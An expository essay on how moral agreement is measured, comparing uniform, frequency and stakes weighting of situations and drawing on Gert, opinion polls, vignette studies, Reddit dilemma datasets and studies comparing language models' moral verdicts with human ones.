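# Frequency weighting and stakes weighting in measuring moral agreement

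## What the claim that people mostly agree about morality measures

Moral agreement is the extent to which people make the same judgments about which actions are right, permissible or wrong. Pollsters measure it, and philosophers cite it, or the lack of it, when they argue about whether there are moral truths. Any single figure for moral agreement depends on how much weight each kind of choice gets. One can weight every kind equally, give common kinds more weight than rare ones, or give the most weight to the kinds with the highest stakes. The same people with the same opinions can appear nearly unanimous under one weighting and badly divided under another.

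In *Moral Disagreement Concerning Abortion*, the philosopher Bernard Gert (2010) argued that people agree on the answers to “the overwhelming majority of moral questions” and disagree about a “small but important number”. He thought this may sound wrong because people hardly ever discuss the questions they agree on. For example, they keep debating abortion but don't debate whether one may torture a person for the enjoyment of sadists.

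Eric Sampson's *The Self-Undermining Arguments from Disagreement*, by contrast, opens with the sentence “Moral disagreement is pervasive.” The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) treats the existence of widespread disagreement as hardly controversial, with capital punishment, euthanasia, abortion and meat-eating as the usual examples, but it also notes that almost everyone accepts that pain is bad and that parents should look after their children. These statements are all compatible, because there can be many disputed moral questions and far more undisputed ones.

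Gert's wording varies on what the majority is a majority of. In one place he counts questions, in another “cases about which moral decisions must be made”, and in a third “matters that are likely to arise”. Counting questions gives a dilemma that comes up once a century the same weight as one that comes up daily, while counting cases gives the daily one more weight. A year later, in *The Usefulness of a Comprehensive Systematic Moral Theory*, Gert (2011) restated the claim but changed the “small” number of controversial questions to “a significant number”. Both versions include the word “important”, which describes how much the disputed questions matter, but a plain count measures only how many there are.

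Gert bases the claim on an argument about what morality is, not on a survey. He describes morality as an informal public system, meaning a shared set of rules with no judge or referee to give final rulings, and compares it to backyard basketball. The players could not start a game unless they agreed on nearly everything likely to come up in it, although they occasionally have a dispute that the rules don't resolve. This is a good argument that people agree about situations they meet constantly, since life together would break down if they judged those differently. It gives much less support to the idea that people agree about rare situations, because people can play together for years without finding out that they disagree about a play that has never happened.

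A *situation* is a kind of choice with morally relevant options, such as finding a stranger's wallet and either handing it in or keeping it. An *occurrence* is one instance of someone facing that choice. A situation may have millions of occurrences a year or almost none. A *verdict* is a person's judgement of which option is right or permissible.

How finely one divides situations affects how much agreement one finds. People in some societies judge polygamy acceptable, and people in others judge it unacceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers who think such conflicts are only apparent can reply that each judgement may apply only to the society of the people who make it. On that reading, polygamy under one set of conditions and polygamy under another are different situations, and people may not disagree about either.

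### Agreement on a single situation

*Pairwise agreement* is the chance that two people drawn at random give the same verdict on a situation. Suppose there are two options and a share *p* of people favours the first. Both people drawn favour the first with probability *p*², and both favour the second with probability (1 − *p*)². Adding the two gives

*a* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

| Split of verdicts | Majority share | Pairwise agreement |
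|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 90 to 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 75 to 25 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 60 to 40 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 50 to 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The lowest possible value here is 0.5, which occurs when the population splits evenly between the two options. Whichever person one draws first, half the population shares that person's verdict, so the second draw matches half the time. The formula can also be written as ½ + 2(*p* − ½)², where the squared term is never negative and is zero only at an even split. A score of 0.52 therefore means almost no consensus, and it is a mistake to read it as “people agree about half of morality”. In very small groups the value can fall below 0.5. Among ten people divided five against five, each person agrees with four of the other nine, which gives 0.44.

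Majority share, the more familiar measure, is the probability that a randomly chosen person sides with the larger camp. It equals pairwise agreement when opinion is unanimous or evenly split. Between those points, pairwise agreement is lower because a pair counts as disagreeing whenever exactly one of its members is in the minority. The gap is widest at a 75 to 25 split.

News reports often use an even cruder measure, counting an issue as agreed once a clear majority falls on one side. Deseret News (2025) summarised that year's Gallup poll on moral issues by saying that Americans “agree on more issues than they disagree on”. It counted having a baby outside marriage as an agreed issue because 67% found it acceptable. If everyone else called it wrong, pairwise agreement on that issue was 0.56, close to the minimum of 0.5 for two possible answers.

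When a question has more than two possible answers, pairwise agreement is the sum of the squared shares of each answer, and its minimum falls to one divided by the number of answers, or a third for three. When Pew Research Center asked Americans about viewing pornography, 52% called it morally wrong, 15% called it morally acceptable, and 32% said it is not a moral issue, which gives a pairwise agreement of 0.40. Merging the last two groups, on the ground that both permit the behaviour, raises the figure to 0.49 although no respondent has changed an answer. Merging is right if a verdict is a judgement about what is permissible, but a researcher who wants to know whether people agree on which matters are moral at all should keep the groups separate.

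### Conduct, reasons and facts

People who agree in their moral judgments may still act differently. Everyone in a town may judge lying wrong while some lie daily and others hardly ever, and a poll on the morality of extramarital affairs does not measure how many people have them. The law can also make people who disagree act alike. Gert observes that when moral argument cannot settle a question such as abortion, a society leaves it to its courts and legislature to decide what people may do. He takes the continuing debate as a sign that the law has resolved the practical question but not the moral one. Someone who observed only behaviour under a well-enforced law would therefore overestimate moral agreement.

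People can also agree on a moral verdict for different reasons. Gert discusses two widely reprinted papers on abortion, by Don Marquis and Mary Anne Warren. Both hold that it is wrong to kill moral agents, meaning beings whom others hold responsible for what they do. Marquis thinks the killing is wrong because it deprives the victim of a future, while Warren thinks it is wrong because the victim is a person. They therefore agree completely about killing an ordinary adult but reach opposite verdicts on abortion, because a fetus normally has a future but lacks most or all of the traits by which Warren recognises persons. High agreement on familiar situations is thus weak evidence of agreement on unfamiliar ones, where people's different reasons may lead them to different verdicts.

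People also reach different verdicts when they believe different things about the world. Two people may agree that a state should execute murderers only if executions deter murder, and still disagree about the death penalty because only one of them believes that executions deter murder. Gert thinks disagreement about facts is the most common cause of moral disagreement, and probably outweighs all the other causes of unresolvable disagreement combined. He draws on hospital ethics committees, including one he served on for decades. Members who disagreed about what to do usually disagreed about a fact, such as the patient's prognosis, and the controversy generally ended once they agreed on the facts.

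He then names four sources of disagreement that can remain when everyone accepts the same facts, and Gert calls these peculiar to moral reasoning:

- People rank harms and benefits differently, as when they weigh lives against freedom in setting a speed limit.
- They differ over whom morality protects besides moral agents, which is the heart of the disputes over fetuses and animals.
- They make different guesses about what would happen if everyone knew that a certain kind of violation was allowed, for instance lying to spare someone's feelings.
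- They interpret the rules differently. Taking a competent patient off a ventilator at the patient's own request may or may not count as killing.

The third of these looks partly factual. Gert distinguishes it from ordinary factual disagreement because it usually concerns a counterfactual that no one can test, and people's answers depend on how optimistic or pessimistic they generally are about human nature.

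Pairwise agreement does not separate the causes of disagreement. A 50 to 50 split scores 0.5 whether people differ over values or over crime statistics. A survey can get closer to purely moral disagreement by writing the facts into the question (“suppose that executions deterred no one”), though respondents may not manage to set aside what they believe. Philosophers have tried to find out how much disagreement would remain if people agreed on the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the word “radical” for disagreements that would persist even in the best circumstances for inquiry that people could hope for. It cites Richard Brandt's 1954 study of the Hopi. Brandt found that the Hopi and white Americans differed in basic moral attitudes, and he did not think differences in non-moral belief could explain this. Critics dispute that reading, and the entry says that confident estimates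 of the radical share may be premature.

Gert's standard is what equally informed, impartial and rational people would say, whereas polls record what people actually say, so a poll full of divided answers does not refute him. He also excludes some disputes as not moral. In his view, contraception and homosexual behaviour break no moral rule, and people who condemn them have confused religion with morality. Yet both are among the 20 behaviours listed in Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*, which reports a May 2026 poll. In that poll, 83% of Americans called birth control morally acceptable and 62% said the same of gay or lesbian relations. Removing such items raises agreement on what remains, but only because the person measuring has first taken a side on which disputes are moral. It seems safer to count whatever people themselves treat as a moral question, and to accept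 the lower figure that may result.

### From one situation to many

An overall score needs a weight for each situation. Write *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on for the pairwise agreement on each of *n* situations and *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on for their weights. The score is the sum of weight times agreement, divided by the sum of the weights:

*A* = (*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

Economists already use a version of this. In *The Cultural Divide*, Desmet and Wacziarg (2018) took 76 questions that the General Social Survey has put to Americans since 1972, computed for each the chance that two random respondents answer differently, and averaged the results with equal weights. The average stayed between 0.482 and 0.500 over the whole period, so two random respondents gave the same answer about half the time. That is far from an overwhelming majority, but the questions go well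 beyond morality (some are about religious practice or confidence in institutions), and 50 of the 76 offer three or more answers, which puts the lowest possible average agreement at about 0.37. In *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity*, Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2015) applied the same idea to 76 countries and relied largely on the World Values Survey's list of questions to avoid choosing their own, but weighting those questions equally was still a choice.

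Three ways of weighting situations matter for measuring moral agreement. *Uniform weighting* counts each kind of situation on a list once. *Frequency weighting* counts each kind in proportion to how often it occurs. *Stakes weighting* counts each kind in proportion to its frequency multiplied by its stakes per occurrence. The *stakes* are how much morally better or worse things go depending on which option the person takes.

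In an invented list of ten kinds of situation, everyone gives the same verdict on eight, so agreement on each of those is 1. Verdicts on the other two split evenly, so agreement on each is 0.5, and any reasonable cut-off would class them as contested. Real numbers are less round. Even extramarital affairs, which 89% of Americans called wrong in the poll that Deseret News reported, have an agreement of about 0.80. Some real splits are nearly even, though. In Gallup's 2026 results, as reported by the Miami Herald, 49% called doctor-assisted suicide acceptable and 45% called it wrong.

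For this list, the general formula simplifies to *A* = 1 − *s*/2, where *s* is the share of the total weight that falls on the two contested kinds. The eight agreed kinds contribute 1 − *s* and the contested kinds contribute *s*/2. The score can range from just above 0.5, when the contested kinds carry nearly all the weight, to just under 1, when they carry hardly any, without anyone changing a verdict.

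## Counting every situation once

Uniform weighting sets every weight in the formula to 1, so the result is the plain average of agreement across the situations on the researcher's list. For the invented list of ten kinds of situation, this gives (8 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.90.

Counting every situation once spares the researcher from saying which situations matter more, but she still has to decide what counts as one situation, and that decision can change the score. Suppose one of the two contested kinds is doctor-assisted suicide, and a colleague replaces that entry with five: assisted suicide for a patient with terminal cancer, with a degenerative nerve disease, with chronic pain, with severe depression, and with no illness but old age. If people split evenly on each of the five, the list now has eight agreed and six contested entries, and the score drops to 11/14, or 0.79, even though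 nobody's views have changed.

| Change to the list | Agreed kinds | Contested kinds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 0.90 |
| Split one contested kind into five | 8 | 6 | 0.79 |
| Split one agreed kind into five | 12 | 2 | 0.93 |
| Merge the two contested kinds | 8 | 1 | 0.94 |

The method doesn't limit a split to five kinds. Splitting one kind of situation that people disagree about into a hundred lowers the score to 0.54, while splitting one they agree about into a hundred, such as dividing theft by the type of object stolen, raises it to 0.99.

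Keeping the list short doesn't solve the problem, since a broad entry can hide agreement. Suppose people split evenly when a pollster asks about assisted suicide in general, but 80% would allow it for a dying patient and only 20% for a healthy person. Pairwise agreement is 0.50 on the general question and 0.68 on each of the specific ones, so the finer division represents people's agreement better here.

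A closely related problem arises in probability theory. Under the principle of indifference, someone with no reason to think one possibility likelier than another should give them all the same probability. If a ball in an urn is either red or not red, red gets a probability of one half. If it is red, blue or green, red gets one third. Philosophers call this the partition problem because the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. A person who is unsure about the urn can draw some balls and correct the starting guess. The weights on a list of moral situations cannot be corrected this way, because polling more people makes the figure for each situation more exact but does not change how much that situation counts.

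### Whether there is anything to count

There may also be no total number of moral questions. Philosophers of language had a similar difficulty with the *principle of charity*. N. L. Wilson proposed in 1959 that a name refers to whichever individual makes the largest number of the speaker's statements true. Donald Davidson later argued for a much broader version. He held that we can understand other people only if we take them to agree with us about most things, since disagreement makes sense only against a background of "massive agreement". This resembles Gert's claim about morality, but it covers beliefs of every sort. Bennett (1985), in *Critical notice of Davidson's Inquiries into Truth and Interpretation*, complained that Davidson asserts this without showing it. Bennett thought it intelligible that a creature with bad luck and a weak intellect could be wrong about most simple matters.

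Before anyone can settle that dispute, they need to know what "most" is a majority of. Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, points out that a person makes a finite number of statements, so one could in principle count them. But a person's *commitments*, which include everything they would assent to if asked and everything that follows from it, have no finite total. Someone who thinks that John has exactly three dogs is also committed to his having more than one, more than two, fewer than four, fewer than five, and so on without end. If John actually has four dogs, this person has made one simple mistake but still holds infinitely many true commitments about how many dogs John has.

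Moral commitments multiply in the same way. Everyone who condemns torturing people for fun also condemns torturing tall people for fun, and torturing people for fun on a Tuesday, so there are endlessly many agreed questions. There are also endlessly many contested questions about abortion, since one can vary the day of the pregnancy, the woman's reasons and her circumstances. The proportion of agreed questions therefore depends on the order in which one lists them. Someone who lists nine agreed questions for every contested one will find 90% agreement however long she continues, while someone who alternates will find 50%. So if “the overwhelming majority of moral questions” means a majority of all possible questions, the claim is neither true nor false until someone specifies a list.

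Jackman's solution is to weight commitments by how entrenched they are instead of counting them. One commitment is more entrenched than another if the person would keep it and drop the other on learning that one of the two is false. The belief that John has exactly three dogs then weighs as much as the whole set of its consequences, and spelling the consequences out adds no weight. A measure of moral agreement needs weights with this property, so that dividing a situation also divides its weight. But entrenchment is a poor choice for these weights because it describes what one person would give up, and two people who disagree may hold their views with very different firmness. Jackman also allows that someone may keep A over B, B over C and C over A, which leaves the weights partly indeterminate.

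### Two vignette studies

In practice, researchers use finite lists of situations, so the result depends on who wrote the list. In two recent studies, people judged short descriptions of bad or questionable behaviour, and the two research teams formed opposite impressions.

Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes free self-assessment tools, surveyed 359 Americans recruited through the online platform Positly (Over and Greenberg, *How To Understand Your Morality, Using Data*, 2025). The team began with 38 principles that might lead someone to call an action wrong, such as dishonesty, illegality and disrespect for authority, then wrote 323 scenarios of behaviour that “some people might consider immoral” (Over and Greenberg, *Research Report*). In one, a person cuts up an old American flag to clean a bathroom. In another, a religious father tells his adult daughter that sex before marriage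 would shame the family. Each participant rated about 130 scenarios on a slider from 0.0 (not at all immoral) to 5.0 (extremely immoral).

In *Understanding Moral Disagreement Through Data*, Over calls the resulting disagreement striking. The standard deviation of the ratings, a measure of their spread, averaged about 1.2 per scenario. It would have been 1.46 if participants had used every position on the slider equally often. Participants gave exactly 0.0 in 8% of all ratings and exactly 5.0 in 18%, and 77% of the scenarios received at least one of each. In one of the most divisive scenarios, a person cooks and eats their own dog after a car has killed it. Of the 118 people who rated it, 26% chose 5.0 and 8% chose 0.0, the two most common answers.

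Some of these figures sound more dramatic than they are. People could disagree more than they do in an even spread. If half chose 0.0 and half chose 5.0, the standard deviation would be 2.5. The 77% figure is even weaker evidence of disagreement, because a scenario had about 145 raters on average and counted if just one person chose each extreme. In a scenario about someone who borrows money from a friend and lies about when they can repay it, ten of 130 people chose 5.0 and one chose 0.0. The next-lowest rating was 1.2, and Over and Greenberg suspect that the single 0.0 may have been a slip. Even for the dog, two random raters have only about a 4% chance of being at opposite extremes.

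The slider also mixes disagreement about whether an act is wrong with disagreement about how wrong it is. Turning the ratings into verdicts requires a cut-off. If every rating above 0.0 means “wrong”, 92% of raters condemned eating the dog, and pairwise agreement on this famously divisive case is 0.85. That cut-off is too low, since someone who leaves the slider at 0.1 probably means that the act is fine. But the choice of cut-off makes a large difference. In another scenario, where a person secretly fantasises about a platonic friend, 15% of raters chose 0.0 and 37.5% gave a rating in the upper half of the scale. Pairwise agreement is about 0.75 if any rating above zero counts as wrong, and 0.53 if only the upper half does.

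In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, Blumenau and Lauderdale (2023) tested moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral intuitions rest on concerns with care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and that liberals and conservatives weigh these concerns differently. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,598 people in the United Kingdom and 2,375 in the United States. The survey used 74 vignettes, adapted from a set that other researchers had written to be free of overt politics. Each vignette describes someone violating one of the five foundations. Each respondent saw six pairs and said which act was more wrong, or that the two were about the same. In one pair, a man lies about how many days he has taken off work, and another man punishes his dog by leaving it out in the rain.

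Blumenau and Lauderdale used these choices to estimate how severe each political group considered each violation. The estimates for left and right had a correlation of 0.94 in the United Kingdom and 0.91 in the United States. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two groups' estimates rose and fell exactly in step. The correlation was 0.82 between US respondents who called themselves strongly liberal and those who called themselves strongly conservative. The lowest figure, 0.63, was for the strongly left and strongly right in the United Kingdom, but it is imprecise because those two groups together made up only 4.5% of respondents there.

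### Why the two studies seem to conflict

Part of the contrast comes from what the lists include. Clearer Thinking looked for anything that some people might object to, including sex, religion and the flag. Blumenau and Lauderdale deliberately left out politically charged behaviour. They wanted to study intuitions, and they argue that a question about abortion would mostly measure the positions people have absorbed from their party. That choice is reasonable for testing a theory of intuition, but it removes many situations where one would expect people to disagree.

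Their second experiment shows how much the items matter. They gave 2,321 Americans pairs of abstract statements from the standard moral foundations questionnaire, and asked which they agreed with more or found more relevant to their moral thinking. One statement was “respect for authority is something all children need to learn”. The correlation between left and right fell from 0.91 to 0.37, and between the strongly liberal and strongly conservative it was 0.05, with wide margins of error because there were only 30 items. The paired format and the statistical model stayed the same, but the wording of the question changed, so the items may not explain the whole drop. Still, it seems unlikely that wording alone could produce a drop this large.

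The response format also affects how much agreement is measured. On a slider, two people who rank every act identically will seem to disagree if one rates each act a point higher. Paired comparisons remove this difference, but they also remove some real disagreement, because a person who thinks that neither act is wrong can still say which is worse. The original vignette study used a five-point rating scale with 416 Americans aged 18 to 40, and found a strong link between ideology and judgments about sanctity. Blumenau and Lauderdale used most of the same vignettes and found no such link. They attribute the difference to survey design and sample, but because both changed at once, nobody can tell how much was due to the format.

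A third difference probably matters more than the list or the format. Over describes the spread among individuals, while Blumenau and Lauderdale compare the averages of groups. Suppose 60% of liberals think one act is worse than another, and so do 60% of conservatives. The groups agree perfectly, yet two people picked at random agree only 52% of the time. A high correlation between left and right therefore shows that ideology explains little of the disagreement about these acts, but not how much disagreement there is. Clearer Thinking's results fit with this. The team estimated how strongly each participant's ratings followed various moral principles, and the strongest positive correlation with conservatism was only 0.39, for a principle based on Christian teaching. Both studies could be right, because individuals can differ a good deal while politics explains only a modest part of the difference,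 at least on matters that politicians don't fight over.

Neither list is a representative sample of the moral situations people face. Blumenau and Lauderdale say this about theirs, and doubt that anyone could define the population of violations to sample from. Surveys of professional ethicists also start from a researcher's list, and internet forums include only the everyday dilemmas that people chose to post.

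### What uniform weighting is good for

Uniform weighting works well for finding out which kinds of case divide people. A rare dilemma then deserves as much attention as a common one, and a researcher can report each item separately instead of averaging. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans consider immoral* describes a 2025 survey on 15 behaviours that Pew picked because people debate them. Even so, 96% of respondents called eating meat acceptable or not a moral issue, and 91% said the same about contraception, while Republicans and Democrats differed sharply on abortion, homosexuality and the death penalty. An average over the 15 would have hidden which behaviours divide people.

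A broad list of situations can also help explain why raters are divided. In the Clearer Thinking data, the dog scenario got an average rating of 4.2 from the 45 raters whose judgments generally followed both impurity and social taboos, and 1.5 from the 15 whose judgments followed neither. The second group is small, but the gap is large, and a survey restricted to common situations would probably not have included this scenario.

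An equally weighted average is also useful for comparisons, provided the list stays the same. Desmet and Wacziarg followed American opinion over several decades and could see whether disagreement on their questions was growing, even though other questions would have given a different level of disagreement. The trend also depends on the list, but with a fixed list, a change in the score can't come from someone splitting an entry.

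### Whether a principled taxonomy would help

The partition problem would remain even if defenders of uniform weighting replaced arbitrary lists with a well-founded classification and counted each category once, because researchers classify for different purposes and keep revising their classifications. Moral foundations theory, the best-known classification in the field, began with five foundations. Its proponents later added liberty as a sixth, then split fairness into equality and proportionality, making seven. That split alone would raise the share of fairness in an equally weighted score from one sixth to two sevenths.

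Clearer Thinking cut its 38 principles to 15 by dropping those that were vague, that didn't improve predictions, or that helped to predict very few people's ratings. It dropped physical pain for the last reason, because the remaining principles already predicted most of what physical pain did. That makes sense for a predictive model, but it would be a strange reason to leave cruelty out of a measurement of how far people agree.

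Categories also contain very different cases. In Blumenau and Lauderdale's data, the foundation that an act violates explains 38% of the variation in severity among British respondents and 31% among Americans, so someone would still have to choose cases within each category. The study had 26 vignettes on care and nine on sanctity. Because the survey software first drew a foundation, with equal probability, and then a vignette within it, each sanctity vignette came up almost three times as often as each care vignette. Foundations and vignettes can't both be weighted equally when the categories differ in size.

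A better rule would be to separate two situations only when the difference between them changes somebody's verdict. Torture on Tuesdays would then no longer count as a separate situation. But this rule also ties the number of entries to the amount of disagreement. If people draw the line on abortion at different weeks of pregnancy, each of those weeks becomes a separate situation, while torture for fun remains a single entry because everyone condemns every version of it. Contested subjects would fill up the list, and the score would come out low for that reason alone.

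Even a perfect classification of situations wouldn't justify weighting them equally. A biologist who wants to know what share of the animals in a forest are predators has to find out how many animals of each species live there. She can't work it out from the share of species that are predators, however good the taxonomy is.

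## Weighting situations by how often they occur

Weighting situations by how often they occur, as a biologist does when she counts animals instead of species, removes most of the distortion caused by splitting entries. If someone replaces assisted suicide with five narrower situations, the five share its occurrences, so their total weight equals that of the original entry. The score changes only if people's verdicts differ between the narrower situations, in which case the more detailed list is more accurate.

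The difficulty now is how to count occurrences. Statisticians call the general version of this the *reference-class problem*, because how frequent something is depends on the class of cases in which we count it. For example, our estimate of a sixty-year-old smoker's risk of dying this year depends on whether we use the death rate for sixty-year-olds or for smokers. The share of moral choices that people disagree about likewise depends on which choices we count.

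### Which choices to count

A researcher could count every moral choice, only those that people experience as moral choices, or only those they report as dilemmas. A woman who walks past a shop without stealing has had a moral choice, although stealing never crossed her mind. A man who gets too much change and hands it back probably does notice that he is doing the right thing. Someone who doesn't want to invite her brother's new girlfriend to her wedding may be unsure enough to ask other people whether she is in the wrong.

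The figures below are invented and describe one person's year. As in the earlier example, people all agree on the uncontested choices and split evenly on the contested ones, so agreement is 1 − *s*/2.

| Choices included | Occurrences | Contested | Contested share (*s*) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 0.9995 |
| Experienced as moral | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 0.975 |
| Reported as dilemmas | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0.75 |

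The number of contested choices falls from 100 to 5, but their share rises from one in a thousand to one in two because the agreed choices drop out faster. Each narrowing multiplies the ratio of contested to agreed choices by *r*c/*r*a, where *r*c is the fraction of contested choices that stay in the count and *r*a is the fraction of agreed ones. Narrowing the count to choices experienced as moral keeps half of the contested ones but fewer than 1% of the agreed ones, so the ratio rises about 53-fold.

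Counting only the choices that people experience as moral therefore raises the contested share only if contested choices are more likely than agreed ones to remain in the count. That is usually a safe assumption, since people tend to notice a choice when they feel torn or expect someone to object. Habits can be an exception. Many people eat meat every day without reflecting on it, although others condemn it, so the count would leave out most of those meals.

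Counting everything also has a problem, because it is unclear how many times the woman outside the shop refrained from stealing. It could be once, once for every item within reach, or once for every minute she stood at the window. By choosing a small enough unit, one can add enough agreed choices to push the score as close to 1 as one likes. So a claim that people agree on 99.9% of their moral choices means little without a stated unit. Researchers can avoid this problem by sampling moments instead of acts and asking what was happening at each one.

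### How often people notice anything moral

Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014), in *Morality in everyday life*, used a method called *experience sampling*. They recruited 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada and signalled them on their smartphones at five random times a day for three days. Each time, participants said whether in the past hour they had committed, been the target of, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act. They reported such an event in 28.9% of 13,240 responses, with moral acts (15.3%) slightly more common than immoral ones (13.6%). About half of the events concerned care or harm.

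The figure includes things that other people did and things that participants only heard about, so it isn't the share of people's choices that are moral ones. It also leaves out moral choices that nobody would report, such as walking past a shop without stealing, and it would have been lower if the question had covered the past ten minutes instead of the past hour. The study also doesn't show how contested the events were. A separate group of 249 people rated the deeds from written descriptions, but the researchers used those ratings to compare religious with non-religious participants, not to measure how much the raters agreed.

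Other methods give much lower figures. In *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* (2023), Atari, Mehl and colleagues asked 581 Americans how much of their daily conversation touched on morality, and the average estimate was 21.5%. They then used short snippets of sound recorded throughout the day by the phones of 542 other people. Coders found moral content in only 4.7% of 50,961 transcribed snippets, even though they were fairly generous and counted “I love you too sweet pea” as an expression of care. A trained classifier found moral content in 2.2% of 111,886 Facebook posts.

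Atari and colleagues think that people overestimate partly because the question prompts them to look for examples, and a few vivid ones come easily to mind. Their recordings came from groups that happened to be available, including breast cancer patients and people who had just separated from a spouse, so the exact percentage may not apply to other people. The percentage also measures only conversation, and people make many choices that they never talk about. Atari and colleagues suggest that morality may guide people by limiting what seems possible to them. If so, people would hardly ever talk about, or even think about, the choices on which they agree most.

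Sometimes the questionnaire limits how many events participants can report. *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* describes a two-week diary study in which participants answered a survey each evening. The survey asked whether someone's wrong behaviour had affected them that day, and whether they had seen or heard of such behaviour affecting someone else. They could report at most one violation of each kind per day.

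### What people bring to a forum

The largest collections of everyday moral problems come from “Am I the Asshole?”, a forum on Reddit. Users describe a conflict they were part of and ask whether they were in the wrong. Others reply with a verdict, usually “not the asshole” or “you're the asshole”, and vote for the replies they like.

In *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) analysed 369,161 posts and 11 million comments from 2018 to 2021. Three of the researchers read about 400 posts and drew up a list of dilemma types, which they refined to 29. The team then had 1,227 online participants label 5,090 posts with these types, and trained a language model on the labels to classify the rest. A post can belong to several types.

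The most common type of situation was doing something that the other person in a relationship disapproves of (44.2% of posts), followed by overreacting to someone's behaviour (35.7%), failing to do what the other person wants or expects (24.0%), and harming someone unintentionally (22.9%). Most of these situations are ordinary. For example, one poster had taken other people's clothes out of the washing machine and not hung them up.

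On average, 31% of the verdicts on a post, weighted by votes, condemned the person who wrote it. The average ranged from 23.6% for failing to do what someone expects to 45.3% for cheating. These averages are weak evidence of how divided the verdicts were. An average of 31% is compatible with any pairwise agreement from 0.57, if every post split 31 to 69, to 1, if readers unanimously condemned 31% of the posters and unanimously cleared the rest.

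An earlier study of the same forum has a similar limitation. In *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-Life Moral Dilemmas*, Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues (2022) used software to group posts by the words they share, then checked the groups by hand and settled on 47 topics. The most common were communication and relationships. They report that 65% of posts in 2018 and 55% in 2019 ended with the verdict "not the asshole". But the forum takes its verdict from the highest-scoring comment, so a post that split readers 51 to 49 can get the same verdict as one on which they all agreed.

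Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, kept the full split of verdicts on each post. They collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and sorted them by majority share into five bands, from 0.5–0.6 up to 0.9–1.0. In a 2025 preprint of the paper, they describe the bands as almost balanced in size. If each band held exactly a fifth of the posts, average pairwise agreement would be between 0.62 and 0.72. This estimate is rough, and commenters can read each other's verdicts before giving their own, but the range is still far below the agreement one would expect across all the choices people make in a day.

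### Why a forum measures doubt

People don't post about choices that seem obvious to them. Yudkin and colleagues define an everyday moral dilemma as a situation in which the right action is uncertain, and they note that the worst cases of harm are probably missing from the data. When a post involved intentional harm, only 39% of the verdicts condemned the poster, a smaller share than for cheating. Someone who has hurt another person for no good reason seldom asks strangers whether it was wrong, and many of those who do ask probably think they had an excuse, so the low figure doesn't show that most people accept deliberate harm.

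The forum also accepts only non-violent conflicts, so violence would rarely appear in the data even if it were common. The mix of topics also changes with the time of year. Nguyen and colleagues found more posts than usual about family and celebrations in the last three days of 2019, and fewer about school and driving.

To check whether Reddit users were unusual, Yudkin and colleagues asked a representative sample of 510 Americans to describe an experience of their own. The dilemma types common on the forum were mostly common in this sample too (the correlation was 0.73), though unintended harm was now the most common. This is good evidence that the forum reflects what other Americans have doubts about, but not of how often they face each kind of choice. The instructions asked for an experience that had made them worry about being in the wrong, and the forum posts also describe such worries.

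Estimating how often a situation occurs from the number of posts about it would require knowing what fraction of its occurrences lead to a post. If that fraction is *q* and there are *m* posts, the situation occurred *m*/*q* times. Suppose a forum has 1,000 posts about refusing a relative a favour, and one in 200 refusals leads to a post. Then there were 200,000 refusals. Suppose the forum also has one post from someone who wonders whether he was silly not to pocket something from an unattended shop, and one in 10 million such occasions leads to a post. Then there were 10 million such occasions, 50 times the number of refusals, even though the forum has 1,000 times as many posts about refusals. None of these studies measures *q*, which could easily differ between situations by a factor of thousands.

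### Language models and forum dilemmas

Researchers now use the same forum to compare the moral judgments of language models with those of people. In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave seven models 10,826 posts and found that the models agreed little with one another, although their combined verdicts came close to the Reddit consensus. In the paper's example, a poster refuses to buy the morning-after pill for a sister who is too anxious to ask the shop staff for it. The seven models gave four different verdicts, and only 3 of the 21 pairs agreed.

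Russo and colleagues studied how closely models match people at different levels of human consensus. They had a model rewrite each post as a neutral story, then discarded any the model still recognised as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma. They asked each model for as many verdicts as there were human judgments, and measured the gap between the share of people and the share of model answers that called the behaviour acceptable. The average gap was 0.25 for the best single models and 0.22 for a panel of several models. Models matched people well where at least 90% of people agreed, but where people split almost evenly, the gap rose to about 0.3 for the panel and 0.34 for OpenAI's GPT models.

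Part of this pattern comes from how the gap is measured. A model that always gives the majority's verdict has a gap of 0.05 when people split 95 to 5, and 0.5 when they split evenly. A model that answers at random has a gap of 0.45 in the first case and none in the second. The models in the study were closer to the one that always gives the majority's verdict, and often gave a single verdict where people were divided. So the result shows that the models' answers vary too little on contested dilemmas, but not that the answers are wrong, since there is no majority verdict to compare them with when people split evenly.

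Separate evidence suggests that models also miss majorities when people are less than unanimous. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), even the largest models chose the majority's preferred action in only 80-odd per cent of scenarios where 80 to 90 per cent of people agreed. The pattern extends beyond everyday conflicts to rare, grave choices. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which covers the allocation of donor organs, warns that models can look aligned in clear cases while differing sharply from people in contested ones.

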